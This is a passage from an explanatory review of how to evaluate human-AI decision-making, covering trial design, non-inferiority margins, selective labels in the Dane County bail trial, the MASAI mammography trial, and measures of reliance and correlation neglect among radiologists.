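A study can also have the same people decide some cases unaided and others with help. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked through three patient cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each clinician to an AI that always showed its prediction or one that withheld predictions it had identified as potentially harmful. Because of the random assignment, a difference between the two groups is good evidence about the effect of withholding. The comparison with unaided decisions is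 weaker because those always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any change. The researchers also shuffled the order of the cases, which keeps the hard ones from all falling in one condition but doesn't remove the effect of practice.

### Whether to randomise cases, people or sites

MASAI randomised cases, with a computer assigning each mammogram to one arm or the other after a radiographer had taken it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that did the same for bail hearings. Court employees gave the judge a printed risk score if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which were coming next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either arm.

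Randomising cases lets the same people work in both arms, so their skill affects both equally. But they can carry lessons from one arm to the other. In the MASAI trial, sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which arm's scans to read. If the software's marks taught them to notice faint tumours, they would also have found more in the sessions without it, and the trial would understate the software's benefit. They also knew which arm they were reading for, which may have affected how carefully they looked.

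Randomising people prevents this kind of carry-over but requires many people. Suppose radiologists' miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a study puts eight radiologists in each arm. Differences between the radiologists alone give the comparison a standard error of 10 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 5 points. The study could not distinguish a real five-point improvement from chance differences between the radiologists in each arm, however many scans each one read.

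When a machine changes how a whole department works, for instance by freeing half its readers for other jobs, it makes sense to randomise sites. Patients at one site tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. The effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per site and *ρ* is the correlation between patients at the same site. With 20 clinics of 5,000 women each and a *ρ* of only 0.001, the divisor is about 6, so 100,000 women provide about as much information as 16,700 independent ones. Recruiting more clinics would help far more than recruiting more women at each.

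### When the same readers see the same cases

In many laboratory studies, every reader judges every case both with and without the machine. Ten radiologists who read 200 scans produce 2,000 pairs of readings, but these aren't 2,000 independent observations. One radiologist may benefit from the machine much more than another, and some scans are ones where the machine helps everybody. For *R* readers and *C* cases, the variance of the average gain is

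(variance between readers)/R + (variance between cases)/C + (remaining variance)/(RC)

Suppose 10 readers each read the same 200 cases, and the gain has a standard deviation of 4 points between readers, 20 between cases and 40 in the residual. The variance of the average gain is then 16/10 + 400/200 + 1,600/2,000 = 4.4, so the standard error is 2.1 points. An analyst who treated the 2,000 reader-case pairs as independent would get a standard error of 1.0. That analyst would call a measured gain of 3 points highly significant, but it is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

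More scans would reduce the second and third terms but not the first, so with ten readers the standard error can't fall below about 1.3 points. An analyst can drop the first term only by giving up any claim about readers outside the study. MASAI's analysis comes close to dropping it. It compares the arms with Fisher's exact test, which treats each woman as an independent observation, and Hernström and colleagues describe no adjustment for readers. The resulting intervals account for the random assignment of women to arms, but not for the possibility that AI would help another sixteen radiologists less.

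### How to set a non-inferiority margin

A machine that saves work may be worth having even if it doesn't reduce errors. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new process is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers choose in advance. The new process passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't sufficient, since a small enough trial will almost never find one.

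The margin is a judgement about how much harm the savings would justify. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and its margin was 20%. The rate under ordinary reading was 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000. AI-supported screening needed about 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women. In effect, the margin allowed up to one extra interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved. A programme so short of radiologists that women wait months for a scan might accept that exchange, while one with plenty of staff might not.

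Margins can also compound. If a clinic replaces its software three times, and each version has a miss rate 20% higher than the last, the final miss rate is 73% higher than the original. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing every version with the original process.

Running a non-inferiority trial carelessly makes it easier to pass, because the arms become more alike. In MASAI, the software failed on 342 mammograms in the AI arm, and these were read in the ordinary way but still counted as AI-supported. They made up 0.6% of the arm, too few to matter. If the software had failed on a third of the arm's mammograms, that third would have been read the same way as those in the control arm.

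### Selective labels and the cancelling term

A court never learns what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. It can therefore count its false negatives (released people who offend) but not its false positives (detained people who would not have offended).

Comparing crime rates with and without a risk score doesn't solve this problem, because a score that led judges to detain everyone would reduce crime and so appear highly successful.

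Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed how to get around the problem by randomising which cases come with advice. Let *N* be the share of all defendants who would not offend if released. The judge either releases these people, correctly, or detains them by mistake, so

false positives = N − people released who do not offend

Nobody can observe *N*. But because chance decides which cases come with advice, *N* is the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. When the evaluator subtracts one arm's false positives from the other's, it cancels:

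change in false positives = released without offending (no advice) − released without offending (advice)

The court can observe both terms on the right. It can also observe the change in false negatives, and adding the two changes gives the change in the overall error rate. If the two kinds of error aren't equally bad, the evaluator multiplies the change in false positives by their relative cost before adding. (One line in the journal article has the sign of the false-positive difference reversed. The theorem that follows it is correct, and so is the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).)

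Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each arm:

| | No advice | Advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 150 | 145 | −5 |
| Released and did not offend | 550 | 575 | +25 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 | −20 |
| All errors if 600 would not offend | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| All errors if 800 would not offend | 400 | 370 | −30 |

The trial doesn't show whether the judge's own error rate is 20% or 40%. Either way, the advice prevents 30 errors per 1,000 defendants.

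The method requires that advice affect what defendants do only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant about a high risk score, and this changed the defendant's behavior, *N* would no longer be the same in both arms. The method also requires that advice in one case not affect the judge's decision in another. To make that more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case, but a judge could still learn general lessons from the scores.

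### Why the machine alone can only be bounded

In this kind of trial, the machine never decides a case by itself, but an evaluator can still calculate what it would have recommended for every defendant. If the judge and the machine agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect which has the higher error rate. If the judge released someone whom the machine would have detained, the outcome shows which was right. But if the judge detained someone whom the machine would have released, the evaluator can't tell which was right, because no one observed what the defendant would have done if released.

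Each of these unresolved cases could count for the machine or against it. If they make up 5% of all cases, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide. Enrolling more defendants wouldn't narrow the range, but combining information from both arms can. The range is narrowest when the judge is seldom harsher than the machine.

With stronger assumptions, an evaluator can replace the range with a single estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this by assuming, roughly, that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, and that every type of defendant has some chance of release. The first assumption is doubtful when the judge knows things that are not in the records. In Dane County, the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the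 arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

### The Dane County trial

The risk score in the trial was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. Someone with a signature bond goes free on a written promise to return to court, while someone given cash bail has to deposit money first. A false positive here means imposing cash bail on someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. (Some people pay the bail and go free anyway.)

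Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and describe the results as an illustration of their method. The judge's decisions compared with the score's recommendations as follows:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge without the score: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
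| Judge with the score: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge with the score: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see the score, and still differed in 24% when the judge did. In most of these disagreements, the judge was more lenient.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy with the score. The change in errors can be calculated by hand from counts that Imai and colleagues published, which use a slightly earlier version of the data. Without the score, 211 of 943 defendants (22.4%) received a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 494 (52.4%) received one and did not commit a new crime. With the score, the figures were 202 (21.3%) and 503 (53.1%) of 948. False negatives therefore fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, for a total reduction in errors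 of about 1.7 points. The judge's error rate without the score could have been anywhere from 23% to 48%.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in the error rate runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. It is wide partly because *N* is equal between the arms only on average, and in any one trial chance puts a few more would-be offenders in one arm. The score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 points. In the best case, if it changed only those decisions and every change corrected an error, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is well inside the interval. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and they adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which can narrow an interval. But this interval would have to shrink by almost half to rule out even a fall of 5.6 points.

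The evidence against using the score alone is stronger, at least on false positives. In the arm without the score, the judge imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the score recommended a signature bond, and a signature bond on 195 for whom it recommended cash bail. Even if the judge was wrong about all 89, the score would have produced more false positives than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 (46%) committed no new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, but they found no clear difference in false negatives.

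Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how the two errors are weighted. The judge was significantly better if an unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. At lower ratios, including equal weighting, the result was inconclusive. The score alone was not significantly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

The same data can test machines that were not part of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, and asked for a recommendation in each case. Following its recommendations would also have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. Anyone could repeat the test with a newer model.

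In the full trial, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants rated five out of six for the risk of new crime, for example, it lowered the share who got a signature bond from 58% to 45%. But the two arms did not differ significantly in the share of defendants who committed a new crime (28% with the score, 27% without), in missed court dates or in days in jail.

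They suspect that the score predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail did little to prevent misconduct. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not with cash bail. This makes "correct" a weaker standard in the accuracy analysis, which counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even though bail would not have prevented the offence in most of these cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what people would do if released without bail, because also considering what they would do with cash bail requires stronger assumptions.

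Griffin and colleagues also mention that the prosecution and defence lawyers saw the score. That is harmless if it changed only their arguments about bail, since those would work through the judge's decision. The other conditions of release are a bigger concern. The recommendation covered how closely to supervise a defendant, and the judge could order monitoring or drug tests, which the accuracy analysis leaves out. If the score led the judge to add supervision to some signature bonds, then a signature bond meant something different in the two arms, and *N* might not cancel exactly.

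### The MASAI trial

MASAI randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI arm, software rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, which made up 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms rated 8 or higher. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them.

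*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with results from the earlier report by Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
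|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Workload fell by 44%. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening met the criterion of being no more than 20% worse. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) mistakenly described the results as significant decreases in interval cancer rates.

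There were so few interval cancers that the upper limit of the confidence interval was about 1.35 times the observed ratio. The AI arm therefore needed at least 11% fewer interval cancers than the other arm to bring that limit below 1.2 and pass the test. A workflow exactly as good as two radiologists would have passed only about one time in four, and raising that chance to 80% would have required about 540,000 women.

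#### Why interval cancers make a good reference standard

Screening also has selective labels, because women whose scans look clear don't get biopsies. Interval cancers reveal many of these missed cancers. Most are found because a woman notices symptoms, so their count doesn't depend on what radiologists or software detected in the scan, unlike the count of cancers found at screening in the London study by Warren and colleagues. The women in MASAI also didn't know which arm they were in, so they had no reason to respond differently to a lump.

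Some interval cancers grow so quickly that they weren't visible at screening. Randomisation should make these equally common in both arms, so they cancel in the difference between the arms, much as *N* does in the bail trial, but not in the ratio. If half of the interval cancers under ordinary reading were invisible at screening, a 20% rise in the total would mean a 40% rise in those a reader could have caught.

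Counting the cancers found at screening is less reliable, because a programme can raise that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity has the same weakness. MASAI calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/420 for the AI arm and 262/355 for the other. The trial assigned women at random, so both arms should have contained about the same number of cancers, but the AI arm recorded 65 more. It had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from any difference due to chance, the 65 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced after the two-year follow-up or never.

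When the trial's interim results came out, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked for the grade and biological subtype of the detected cancers, to check for overdiagnosis in the AI arm. Hernström and colleagues later provided them. AI-supported screening did not find more low-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, than the control arm did. But of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. If AI is finding dangerous cancers early, there should be fewer advanced cancers in the next screening round.

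#### Why the trial can't separate its parts

The AI arm differed from ordinary screening in several ways. Most scans had one reader instead of two, and radiologists knew each scan's risk score before reading it, could see the software's marks afterwards, and received an instruction about the riskiest scans. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. They call this a "beneficial bias" because readers should raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, knowing that cancer is rare among them, and look harder at high-risk scans.

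The results therefore apply to the whole workflow. The marks might account for all the extra cancers found, while losing the second reader caused a few to be missed, in which case keeping two readers and adding the marks would find even more. Or the scores might account for most of the gain, and a clinic could do without the marks. MASAI had no arm with a single unaided reader, so it can't show how much the second radiologist contributed. A hospital that bought the same software but hid the scores, or used it to replace a reader on every scan, couldn't assume it would get the same results.

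The AI arm found 20% more cancers at screening than the control arm among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. If so, the result also depends on their experience with it. The change could also be due to chance.

Researchers could separate the effects of the reading rule and the marks by randomising them independently. Two versions of the reading rule (one reader for most scans, or two for all), each with the marks on or off, would give four arms. Every woman would count towards both comparisons, so estimating the average effect of each part would take no more women than in a two-arm trial. Estimating how the marks' effect differs between a lone reader and a pair would take four times as many women for the same precision, which is more than 420,000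 for a trial of MASAI's size.

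## Finding where a joint system loses accuracy

A trial such as MASAI can show that one way of working leads to fewer errors than another without showing why. Anyone who wants to improve a joint system needs to know the reason. Radiologists who ignore good advice need different help from those who accept bad advice, and if the radiologist's judgment and the machine's output contain the same information, no training will make the pair much more accurate than either alone.

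### How often pairs fall short

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these experiments predate generative AI. On average, human-machine pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39). Against the same baseline, pairs did 0.27 worse on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They did 0.19 better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

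The result depended on whether the human or the machine was better alone. The pair beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, but fell 0.54 short of the machine when the machine was better. One experiment in the collection used the same interface for different tasks, with a machine that was 73% accurate on each. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, still below the machine's 73%.

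Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That may be true, but the results can be explained without it. The machine raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by only nine on the birds. Across all the experiments, people gained more from a stronger machine (0.74) than from a weaker one (0.46). They fell short of the stronger machine because they started further below it and didn't take enough of its advice to catch up.

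The standard is also slightly too high, because chance inflates the score of whichever party does better. If the two are equally accurate, the higher score will overstate their true accuracy by about half a standard error on average.

Newer evidence doesn't show that the shortfall is fading, though there was some reason to think so by 2025. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, pointed out that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* tested generative AI and barely overlap with the earlier set, yet the pairs again did worse than the better party alone. The shortfall of 0.35 mentioned earlier drops to 0.20 without eight outliers among the 54 experiments, but remains statistically significant. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably covers few of the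 newest models. But the same pattern appears in data that Shi and colleagues collected in the summer of 2026, where people who saw Claude Sonnet 4.6's suggestions did worse than Sonnet alone.

*AutoAnalysis* found that pairs with some division of labour, where the human and the machine handled different parts of a task, gained more over the human alone and fell less far short of the better party. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show anything. The *AutoAnalysis* finding needs to be tested in a trial, because the paper also tested many other features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

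Two subtractions give a first diagnosis of a particular pair. Campagner and colleagues trace complementarity to each party's ability to correct the other's errors. As long as people keep any answer that the machine shares:

gain over the human = (cases where the person adopts correct advice) − (cases where they adopt wrong advice)

gain over the machine = (cases where the person rejects wrong advice) − (cases where they reject correct advice)

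In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted correct advice in about 7% of all cases and wrong advice in under 3%, so the pair was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the human alone. People rejected wrong advice in about 10% of cases and correct advice in about 14%, so the pair was about 3.5 points less accurate than the machine alone. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in their clinical studies, where a much stronger machine can discourage people from correcting it. That would reduce the share of cases in which people reject wrong advice.

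These counts locate the lost accuracy, but they can't show whether anyone could have known better at the time.

### Following advice too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The method applies to cases where the person's own answer differs from the machine's, so the evaluator has to record the person's answer before showing them the machine's. A person's reliance level is the share of these cases in which they switch to the machine's answer.

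The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better overall. The rational benchmark is the score of someone who looks at each case, knows how often each party is right on cases like it, and chooses accordingly. The gap between these scores is the most the pair could gain from choosing well in each case.

Suppose a radiologist and a machine read 1,000 scans. They agree on 800, of which 740 are right. The other 200 are of two kinds:

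| Disagreements | Machine right | Radiologist right | Radiologist followed the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary scans | 80 | 20 | 80 times |
| 100 scans showing an implant | 30 | 70 | 60 times |

The machine alone gets 740 + 110 = 850 right, the rational baseline. The best policy is to follow it on the ordinary scans and ignore it on the others, which gives 740 + 80 + 70 = 890, the rational benchmark. Suppose that, within each kind of scan, the radiologist can't tell when the machine is right. The pair then gets 854 right. It has achieved complementarity, but it has gained only four of the 40 right answers it could have added to the machine's total.

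To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. This radiologist followed the machine in 140 of the 200 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker, if obliged to follow it 140 times, would do so on all 100 ordinary scans and 40 of the others, and would get 874 right. The missing 36 answers then divide into two losses:

- Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too seldom. Here it is 890 − 874 = 16 answers, or 40% of the possible gain.
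- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Here it is 874 − 854 = 20 answers, or 50%.

Reliance loss and discrimination loss have different remedies. Someone with a large reliance loss may misjudge how accurate the machine is, and publishing its record could help. If the discrimination loss is large, the person needs to know where the machine fails, for instance that it misreads implants.

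Correcting the reliance level alone can lower accuracy, so reliance loss does not measure what a clinic would gain from that change. Suppose managers tell the radiologist to trust the machine less, and the radiologist now follows it on 60 ordinary scans and 40 with implants. The reliance level is now 50%, the level the ideal decision-maker would choose, so reliance loss is zero and all of the loss is discrimination loss. But the pair gets 850 right, four fewer than before, because the radiologist has given up more good advice than bad.

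### Why hindsight is a poor test

Many studies define good reliance as following the machine when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure good reliance, uses a version of this definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements into four outcomes by who was right and whether the person switched.

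The usual definition of over-reliance and under-reliance depends on whether the machine is right, which nobody knows when making the decision. In the example, the ideal decision-maker follows the machine on 20 ordinary scans where it is wrong and ignores it on 30 scans with implants where it is right. These count as 20 cases of over-reliance and 30 of under-reliance, although no one with the same information could have done better.

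The definition can also support contradictory conclusions about whether someone should follow the machine more or less. Suppose the machine is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and someone accepts 55 of its 70 correct answers and 25 of its 30 wrong ones. They are right 60 times. Most of their 40 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow the machine less, but they would have been right 70 times if they had always followed it. They accepted wrong advice slightly more often (83%) than correct advice (79%), so the main problem is poor discrimination between the two. Guo and colleagues found this kind of contradiction in published studies.

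They also object that the usual count treats all mistakes alike. Following the machine does little harm on average when the person and the machine were equally likely to be right, but a lot when there was strong evidence against the machine's answer. Their own measures use expected score, which can weight misses and false alarms differently.

The method's weak point is estimating the benchmark. In the example, the evaluator knew that implants mattered. In real data every scan is different, and an evaluator who treats each one as its own category will wrongly conclude that the ideal decision-maker is never wrong in a disagreement. This gives an upper limit of 940 in the example, the score of the perfect selector described earlier, and reintroduces the hindsight the method is supposed to remove. Guo and colleagues obtain a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the groups on held-out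 data. An evaluator should report both limits. If they are far apart, the evaluator can't tell from the data how much accuracy the pair is losing.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, using the upper limit and checking their conclusions with the lower one. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the machine was so much better than the people that even ideal choices between the two would barely have beaten it, so no explanation or training could have produced much complementarity. In a study that used questions from the US law school admission test, people accepted more of the AI's wrong answers when they saw explanations, and the original researchers blamed over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI a little too often, but that nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the third study, people predicted whether defendants would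 be re-arrested. With the AI's help, they beat unaided people when giving a probability but not when giving a yes or no, so part of the loss may come from the form of answer the system requires.

### When advice repeats what a person already knows

One reason people follow advice in the wrong cases is correlation neglect, the double-counting of shared evidence described earlier. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* derives how much this increases the squared error when someone estimates a number, such as the size of a tumour.

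The formula measures evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the human's own evidence and τ_A that of the machine's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has. Someone working alone has an expected loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Someone who takes the machine's advice and ignores the overlap has a loss of

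1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the person's loss if all the evidence really were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap, which arises partly because the machine adds less evidence than it seems to and partly because the person counts the shared facts twice.

Take τ₀ = 1, τ_H = 3 and λ = 0.8, so that the human already knows four-fifths of what the machine knows:

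| Precision of the machine | Human alone | Machine alone | Human who ignores the overlap | Human who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.231 |
| 3.5 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.233 | 0.220 |

With a machine of precision 1, T is 5 and the loss is 0.2 + 1.6/25 = 0.264, which is worse than the person's loss of 0.250 without advice. Ideal use of the same advice would have reduced the loss only to 0.247, so the possible gain was smaller than the actual harm. With a machine of precision 3, the loss falls to 0.241, which is better than either party alone, although the person gets only about half of the available benefit. In this example, advice starts to help once the machine's precision passes 2.4. Above about 3.21, the machine does better alone.

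The switch to automation happens because the person keeps counting the shared facts twice, even as the machine improves and leaves less for them to add. Eventually the double counting adds more error than the person's own knowledge removes. The last column shows how much this result depends on assuming that the mistake persists. A person who allows for the overlap never does worse than the machine, because they can always pick out what they alone know.

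The framework's claim that automation is inevitable also assumes that the machine can keep gathering evidence. Suppose the machine in the example has access only to written records, which limit its precision to 3. It then never reaches the 3.21 it needs to outperform the pair, even though the person keeps making the mistake. In medicine, a machine might face such a limit if it lacks what a doctor learns from examining the patient. The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time, and including it would favour automation sooner.

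The method in the 2024 framework can miss correlation neglect because it looks for mistakes where the human and the machine disagree. In the earlier blood test example, both the doctor and the machine would put the chance of disease at 31%, too low to treat if the threshold is 50%. The doctor then counts the test twice, arrives at 64% and treats. An evaluator who looked only at yes-or-no answers would see that the doctor and the machine agreed not to treat, but that the patient was treated anyway. Asking for probabilities before and after the advice would reveal the double counting.

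### What happened when radiologists saw an AI's predictions

The best evidence on this mechanism comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray on its own, with the patient's clinical history, with predictions from CheXpert (an algorithm published in 2019), or with both. Some radiologists read the same cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how each person's estimate changed with the algorithm's advice.

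The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of the algorithm and the radiologists would have scored 0.88. When the radiologists could see the algorithm's estimates, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the algorithm's but became no more accurate on average. By contrast, seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm lacked, reduced their error by 4%.

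The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. If their only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its advice would have helped them less than it should, but not hurt them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared three models of how radiologists revise their estimates. In the best-fitting model, radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have (0.26, against 0.88 for their own evidence), and they treat it as independent of what they saw in the X-ray.

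An invented case shows how that can push someone the wrong way. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist estimates from a scan that the patient has a 50% chance of having it, and the AI then gives 30%. To someone who knew nothing else, 30% would be a warning, since it is three times the usual rate. The radiologist treats it as one and, with the weights above, raises the estimate to about 59%. But the AI based its lower estimate on the same shadow that had already alarmed the radiologist. Someone who understood this might well have lowered theirs.

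Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea by sorting cases by the effect this mistake should have. Where it should leave the advice helpful, radiologists' estimates moved an average of 9.5 percentage points closer to the correct answer. Where it should mislead them, their estimates moved 4.2 points further away. The sorting depends on the researchers' own estimates of how much evidence each prediction carried, so this is a check on the model and not independent proof. The correct answer was defined as the average view of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The main results held under several other definitions.

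For most patients, the best arrangement was for either the radiologist or the AI to decide alone. Having a radiologist decide after seeing the AI's prediction was rarely best, though it would have been for many more cases if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The finding applies to these radiologists and this rather old algorithm, but it suggests that a hospital could hide the AI's output on cases where it tends to mislead. Comparisons of assisted and unassisted radiologists often leave out this option.

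Other experiments make the explanation, correlation neglect, less certain than the result. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict on whether this was more likely than not. Two other models of belief revision fitted the 60,252 pairs of estimates better than the one Agarwal and colleagues used. When the AI's verdict was "over 21", people who had already put the chance above about 62% hardly changed their estimates, whereas someone who mistook agreement for fresh evidence would have grown more confident. But these participants were members of the public who received only a verdict, while the radiologists received a probability, which leaves more room for misreading. An evaluator shouldn't assume correlation neglect in a new system without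 measuring it.

Radiologists also differ in how much they gain from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the radiology data across 15 findings and found an error rate of 9.9% without the AI and 9.4% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more than others with similar calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, better calibration was associated with a larger gain, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. The calibration result fits the suggestion by Vaccaro and colleagues that knowing when to trust oneself matters, but it weakens in some versions of the analysis and doesn't show that training people to be better calibrated would help.

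People may also change how they use a machine as they get used to it, which a short experiment can't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. Their reliance level changed, but it is harder to establish whether their discrimination also improved, because the hospital has no independent record of who was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, radiologist and software agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses may have been mistaken, but treatment could also have cleared some of the clots.

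### Whether complementarity is worth measuring

Pairs rarely achieve complementarity, and Ferrario and colleagues argue that it can't serve as a gold standard by itself. They say it lacks a theory of how people and machines reconcile their answers. Evaluators can establish it only after the correct answers are known, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which answer to trust for the current patient, and it may not survive a software update. It compares the pair only with its own members, and a good average can hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse. They also say it ignores how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve.

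One proposal is to treat complementarity as one piece of evidence that a human-machine process is reliable, alongside other evidence such as its stability after updates and the competence of the people involved. A patient or a regulator could then use all this evidence to judge whether to accept the process's conclusions. The proposal also includes measuring "efficient complementarity", which accounts for the effort needed to achieve the gain.

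The critique can be partly answered. Campagner and colleagues, who cite it, derive conditions for complementarity from how often each party corrects the other, and the models of overlap explain why these corrections sometimes fail. This is at least the beginning of a theory. The objection that complementarity is known only afterwards also applies to a test's sensitivity and a surgeon's record, which people reasonably use to make decisions about new cases. The objection is still a reason to measure complementarity again after each update.

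The point about the size of the gain and the time it takes is stronger, as the scan example shows. The pair got four more scans right than the machine alone. At 2.8 minutes a case, the average in the radiology experiment, reading all 1,000 scans takes about 47 hours, or nearly 12 hours of a radiologist's time for each additional right answer. A yes-or-no verdict on complementarity leaves this out, but an evaluator can show it by reporting the losses and the hours, without needing a different concept.

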